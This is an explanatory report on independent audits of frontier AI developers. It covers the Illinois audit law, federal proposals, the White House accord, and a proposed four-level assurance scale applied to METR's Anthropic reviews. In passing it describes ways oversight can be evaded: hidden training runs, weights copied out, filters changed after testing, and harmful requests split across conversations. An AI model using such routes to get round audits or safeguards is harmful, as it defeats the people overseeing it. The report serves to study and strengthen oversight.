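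The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

### One developer's first audit

Suppose a company in Chicago trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Illinois counts both, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold. The company earns $620 million in 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Its duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days later, on 31 March.

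By then the company must have published a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that its staff use. The Chicago company writes that it will test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it or using it extensively internally. Any model that scores above 40 on the test will need extra filters.

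The company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from the company could also audit it. The Act also does not limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for finance but hardly at all for AI safety.

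The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company has had to publish. The company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. If the auditor finds, for example, that 300 engineers used a model for two weeks before anyone tested it, in breach of the company's own framework, it must report a material deviation, explain how it happened and recommend how to prevent a recurrence. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, describe the methods and evidence, disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

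The auditor has much less basis for judging whether 40 is the right threshold, because Illinois requires the company to explain how it sets thresholds but does not set any itself. The company could raise the threshold to 60 if it published the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would then judge it against 60. The audit therefore mainly verifies whether the company follows its own rules and does not validate the model as safe.

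The audit also covers the company's duty not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. An auditor who reads both the public and unredacted versions of a risk assessment can check whether the public one is misleading. METR made this kind of comparison at Anthropic by invitation, whereas an auditor in Illinois would have a legal right to the documents.

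If the auditor delivers its report on 1 September 2028, the company has until 1 October to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but where possible it must describe what it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The Act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions, even if they ask for access, whereas a bank examiner can read a bank's complete file.

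A bad report does not stop the company from releasing or using the model. The attorney general could sue it for breaking its own framework, but nobody else can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.16 per cent of the company's revenue, and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum for large platforms, 6 per cent of revenue, would be about $37 million. The publicity would probably hurt a company of this size more than the penalty, so the redactions are especially important.

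### Federal bills and the White House accord

Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires audits that are at least as strict. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a federal requirement. Its supporters include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and in September 2026 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on it. It had not become law by early October.

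In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Like Fathom's plan, it relies on licensed IVOs. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend violators. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to verify their compliance and judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The second task would let an IVO conclude that the Chicago company's threshold of 40 was too high. The center could also refer bad results to the attorney general.

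That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a stricter system in which qualified third parties would test advanced models for four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Illinois, by contrast, audits the company's compliance rather than testing the model itself.

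The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
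3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The structure resembles the one that large banks use for their models, with an outside auditor in place of the government examiner. The accord names no auditors and does not define what qualifies an auditor or makes one independent. It sets no criteria or test methods, and companies don't have to publish the results. It does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law over time might make sense, and they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

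### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Scholl objects that if developers choose and pay their IVOs, they will prefer those that check the government's minimum requirements quickly and cheaply, and stricter IVOs will lose clients. Buyers correct this in many markets. Someone who buys a building, for example, does not want it to burn down. But Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since neither they nor the developer would bear all the losses from a disaster.

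He also doubts that penalties would restrain the verifiers, because penalties tend to be late and small. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. Official recognition of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis did not stop banks from shopping for good ratings.

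Assigning verifiers at random would prevent such shopping. Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods, but it need not. Gujarat assigned its auditors at random and still paid the most accurate ones more, so they could compete on accuracy. The repeat checks needed to measure accuracy would be harder to arrange for AI.

Supporters of IVOs offer the partial answer that businesses buying AI products have a reason to want strict checks. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* argues that when an AI product causes harm, people usually sue the business that used it, such as a lender or hospital, rather than the company that built the underlying model. Dave Garland, an investor in property technology, told Fathom that when a vendor claims independent validation he asks "validated by whom, and under whose financial leverage?" Insurers, who avoid systems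 they can't assess, could also demand credible evidence. Shared standards would help buyers and insurers tell a thorough assessment from a paid-for badge, and the government could withdraw a poor verifier's licence.

This answer works best for ordinary losses. A lender that could face a discrimination lawsuit will care how well its model was tested. It has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because nobody would sue the lender for that. Scholl's objection is therefore most serious for the catastrophic risks that Illinois and the federal bills address. The threat of withdrawing a licence also helps, but only if the government can identify a lenient verifier before a disaster happens.

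Scholl and Fathom also disagree about how separable technical findings are from politics. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argued that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl replies that the facts about vaccine safety have not kept vaccines out of politics. An IVO could still establish how often a model helps with a dangerous task, even if people continue to disagree about what rate is acceptable.

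### Minimal compliance and the right to withdraw

Making audits compulsory can limit what they achieve. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. New York's hiring audits support his point, since at least one auditor reduced its broader method to the city's ratio. The Chicago company could likewise hire a firm that checks its files each year without questioning its tests.

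Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, worries that without a strong legal duty, companies may treat testing as a performance to reassure the public. A company can also end a voluntary check when it becomes uncomfortable, as the terms of METR's spring assessment of four developers allowed. Illinois law requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit, though they can replace an auditor they dislike.

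Anthropic's proposal for legislation, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, suggests how a law could demand more than minimal compliance. An independent evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models. It would then publish its own view of how serious the risks are and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, which it could not do by only checking files. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's design and cost, but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including criticism of how the developer treated them.

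## A proposed scale of assurance for AI audits

From 2027 Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers, but its law has no scale for rating how thorough an audit is. One auditor might spend three weeks testing a single product while another spends a year with access to everything, and both could publish a favourable opinion. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. A level indicates how much confidence readers can place in the auditor's conclusion. It does not measure safety, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

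Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024. He then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

### The four levels

The costs in this table are the group's own loose estimates. An API is the interface through which outside software uses a model.

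| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One AI system and the decisions about it | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Everything the company does | Everything, including attempts to deceive the auditor |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of the model through an API, its chain of thought, some internal documents | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, staff in several departments | Model weights, training data, any document or employee, automated monitoring | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections |
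| What the auditor takes on trust | Most of the company's statements | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that it tests whether each model could help someone make biological weapons before its staff may use the model. An AAL-1 auditor reads the policy, interviews the people responsible and tests one model. This would expose an obvious contradiction, but the auditor would not learn whether the developer skipped the test for other models.

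At AAL-2 the auditor takes a sample of models, compares the test dates with the dates staff got access, and reruns some of the tests. A sample can still miss the problem. If the company skipped the test for 2 of its 40 models and the auditor checks 10, the chance of missing both is (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39), or 56 per cent.

An AAL-3 auditor checks all 40 models and looks for any that the company left off its list. One method is compute accounting, which compares the work the company's chips could have done with the work its records account for. With 100,000 chips, a company has 876 million chip-hours a year. If the records account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 44 million would be enough to run 20,000 chips for 90 days, so the auditor could not rule out a hidden training run of that size.

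At AAL-4 the auditor assumes the company may have falsified its records. Several independent teams arrive without notice, inspect the hardware and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

The lowest level, AAL-1, is much closer to existing practice. The group counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk from Anthropic's models among the first AAL-1 audits. It concedes that some other professions would not call such work an audit, but includes the work because it provides better evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

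### Why the proposal starts with the lower levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be defined as those that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

They weigh the cost of an audit against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Auditors can already do AAL-1 work, and for a less capable model the extra certainty of a higher level may not justify the expense. The most capable models pose the greatest risks, so their developers should have to support their claims with evidence. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness, a policy that staff ignore, or a company that publishes only its favourable test results.

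The group expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026. It thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. The main obstacle is completeness. An auditor who wants high confidence has to rule out actions such as an employee switching off a safety feature, which takes moments, or carrying out a model's weights on a USB stick.

Cryptography may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but this still takes too much computing to be practical at scale. Researchers have also run tests inside protected hardware that hides the auditor's questions from the company and the company's model from the auditor, but so far only with small models that are not in commercial use.

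Simpler methods rely on people, such as embedded auditors and staff who report omissions. These methods work badly if staff are afraid to talk. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, wrote that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to third parties.

### Auditing the company as a whole

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

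- The auditor examines the public product while staff use a riskier model internally.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test. AISI had this difficulty with GPT-5.5.
- Safe parts form an unsafe whole. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request but complete it in harmless-looking pieces across several conversations.
- The company protects its product well and its model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

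They therefore want the lead auditor to examine models, computing hardware and governance together. The audit should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. This scope is much wider than the catastrophic risks that the Illinois law covers.

### Findings that lapse

Suppose a developer changes a product three times a month, and each change has a 10 per cent chance of undermining an auditor's assumptions. The chance that the assumptions still hold after three months is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. An annual audit would probably be out of date for most of the year.

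Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents when they happen. Automated monitoring would track whatever can change from one day to the next, such as a model's answers through its API. Each finding would list the conditions on which it depends and lapse, or drop to a lower level, when one of them fails. These examples are invented:

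| Finding in March | Condition | Later event | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives no significant help with cyber-attacks | It cannot run code | In May the company lets it run code | The finding lapses until a new test |
| Filters stop 98 per cent of the auditor's attacks | The filter settings stay the same | In June the company loosens one filter | The finding lapses until a new test |
| A committee approves every release | The committee keeps its powers | None | The finding stands until the yearly review |

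It is hard to decide which changes should trigger a review, and there is no agreed threshold yet. Reviewing every adjustment would take up all of the auditors' time, but if they rely on the company to report important changes, it may overlook one. Automated checks would reduce this reliance, and a tool called stampr-AI already looks for changes in a model by querying its API.

The group also proposes a standard report that states the scope and exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended repairs. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding. Some of this is already happening. METR's spring report on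 four developers begins with the exact period it assessed, 16 February to 16 March, and a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### METR's Anthropic assessment on the scale

METR's autumn study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a useful case to rate on the scale because METR described its working conditions in detail. The ratings in the last column are an interpretation and do not come from METR or Brundage and colleagues.

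| Criterion | METR at Anthropic | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 weeks | AAL-1 or AAL-2 |
| Scope | The whole company, but only one question | Narrower than AAL-2 |
| Records | Data on computing power, scores of unreleased models, internal documents | AAL-2 |
| Interviews | About 15, with the most sensitive topics excluded | Partly AAL-2 |
| Reliance on the company | Two Anthropic researchers collected data and did some of the analysis | AAL-1 |
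| Later monitoring | None as part of the study | AAL-1 |
| Independence | No fee and disclosed terms, but free computing and broad redaction rights for Anthropic | Partly AAL-2 |

METR also saw forecasts of future models' performance, according to its own summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Few outsiders have had access to records of this kind. But someone who distrusts Anthropic will judge the study by the weakest row of the table, because a company that wanted to mislead METR could have done so through the data its own staff selected. They would rate the study as an AAL-1 audit with unusually good access. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", but an auditor can be free to interpret the evidence and still depend on the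 company to supply it. The six METR staff due to work inside Anthropic could provide the continuing checks that this study lacked.

METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report is a clearer example of AAL-1. METR examined a single section of the report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence carried over from a previous review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Even with this limited access, METR found a serious fault in the report's argument, although this kind of review would not detect concealed evidence.

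### Building a profession of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without a certificate could do technical work under an accredited lead auditor, which would let university researchers gain experience. The programme would be stricter than California's new register of auditors.

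The group would put auditors under a nonprofit oversight body modelled on the one for accountants. A government would approve the body's standards. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, or give a second team the same access and have it repeat an audit, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Several governments would appoint members of its board, many of them from outside AI and auditing, so that neither a single government nor the industry could control it. Until such a body exists, the group wants funders to pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how many audits take place and whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

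Legal protection for good-faith testing is an older demand. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbour" because testers feared that companies would close their accounts or sue them, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. Speakers at a workshop that October repeated the request and called for shared terminology, Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports.

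Brundage and colleagues add that professional auditors need protection too, because a small firm may refuse to examine the riskiest models if a developer could sue it over a critical report that lowers the share price. They would protect only people who follow published rules and do not misuse what they find. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law. Badly drafted protection could leave neither the developer nor the auditor responsible when an audited model causes harm.

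Evaluators have started to set standards for themselves. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and four other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, the limits on their access and publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It also requires that their pay not depend on the result and that they choose their own methods.

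In the September 2026 letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators went further and asked for the same access as a developer's own safety staff, which is far more than an AAL-1 auditor receives. In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyber-attacks, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Two days earlier, the Trump administration had stopped blocking American laboratories from giving the UK's AISI early access to their models. Access can therefore depend on governments as well as developers, which is one reason to give an oversight body support in several countries.

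### Who would pay for a higher level

A standard for AI audits does not create customers for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will make one possible.

An audit of one model could be useful to the insurers of every business that uses it. Suppose an insurer sells each of these businesses $10 million of cover, and estimates the yearly chance of a full claim at 2 per cent with an unaudited model and 1.5 per cent with an audited one. The expected yearly loss per customer falls from $200,000 to $150,000, and the savings from between 6 and 12 customers would pay for an AAL-1 audit in one year. All of these figures except the audit's cost are invented, and insurers have very little data from which to estimate the real ones.

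The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms for audited models. It also helps fund AVERI, and two of Brundage's co-authors work there, so it has an interest in the idea. Some other insurers have moved to exclude AI from their policies. The group wants governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, because a business that believes its ordinary policy covers AI has no reason to buy a special one.

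Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses. An insurer that caps its payment at $10 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $10 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to pay to investigate the larger risk. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the everyday use of AI better than the deep uncertainties of developing it.

Governments could require a certain assurance level before they buy AI for hospitals or the armed forces. This would quickly create demand for audits without a general law on them. It would not reach a developer that sells nothing to governments, or one that keeps its most powerful model for internal use.

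### The developers' narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's members, who are AI developers, use outside assessors to confirm their own results, test a model by different methods, and add expertise or staff they lack. Outside assessment supplements internal work, and the developer decides when it is worth having. For instance, if a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold in the company's tests, an outside assessor might rerun those tests. A model far below the threshold might need only a limited check.

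This uses scarce experts efficiently, and some of the work is the same as at AAL-2, where auditors also repeat internal tests and examine the argument that a model is safe. The weakness is its reliance on the developer's own tests to measure how far a model is from the threshold. If those tests overstate the distance, the company will also underestimate its need for outside help. An outsider who answers only the developer's questions is also unlikely to find a riskier internal model that nobody mentioned. Outside biologists who help a company design a test do valuable work, but their role is closer to that of its staff than to that of independent auditors.

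### Scarce auditors, deep access and early standards

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR needed about 28 person-weeks to examine one question at Anthropic. If an AAL-2 audit covered three questions of that size in each of the four risk areas, it would take 336 person-weeks, or about seven people for a year. Auditing ten developers a year would then take about 73 people, which is about a quarter of the field if it has 300 people. That is possible, but it would leave few people for AAL-3 audits, and a biosecurity specialist can't do the work of an expert on deception.

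By the same arithmetic, the price of AAL-2 looks low. At an assumed $500,000 a year per specialist, $1 million pays for 92 person-weeks, or about three studies like METR's. A government that requires AAL-2 before enough auditors exist may therefore get cheap audits that deserve a lower rating. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want regulators to consider the number of qualified auditors when they set requirements.

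Deep access increases the risk of theft, because every outsider who can reach a model's weights is one more person a thief could bribe or hack. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises with monitored computers. The company can also divide the most sensitive material among several auditors, but then none of them sees all of it, and abstraction errors become more likely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who work for several developers to spread good safety practices between companies, but these auditors could also spread methods for building more powerful models.

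Early standards can preserve bad methods. Once a score becomes a target, companies work to raise the score rather than to improve what it measures, and a committee that needs years to revise a test cannot keep up with models that change in months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. AEF-1 carries little of this risk because it sets terms of work and disclosure, which will still be useful when today's tests are obsolete. A government contract that names a particular benchmark would carry much more risk.

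The scale's levels depend mainly on access, time and protection against deception, but an auditor with complete access can still use a test that measures the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the settings of the test. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought but still could not get a reliable time horizon for it. Brundage and colleagues do require auditors to use valid tests, but a reader who sees only "AAL-3" may assume that the tests are as good as the access. Auditors could prevent this by reporting separately how sure they are that the company's account is true and how well their tests predict what the model will do in use.
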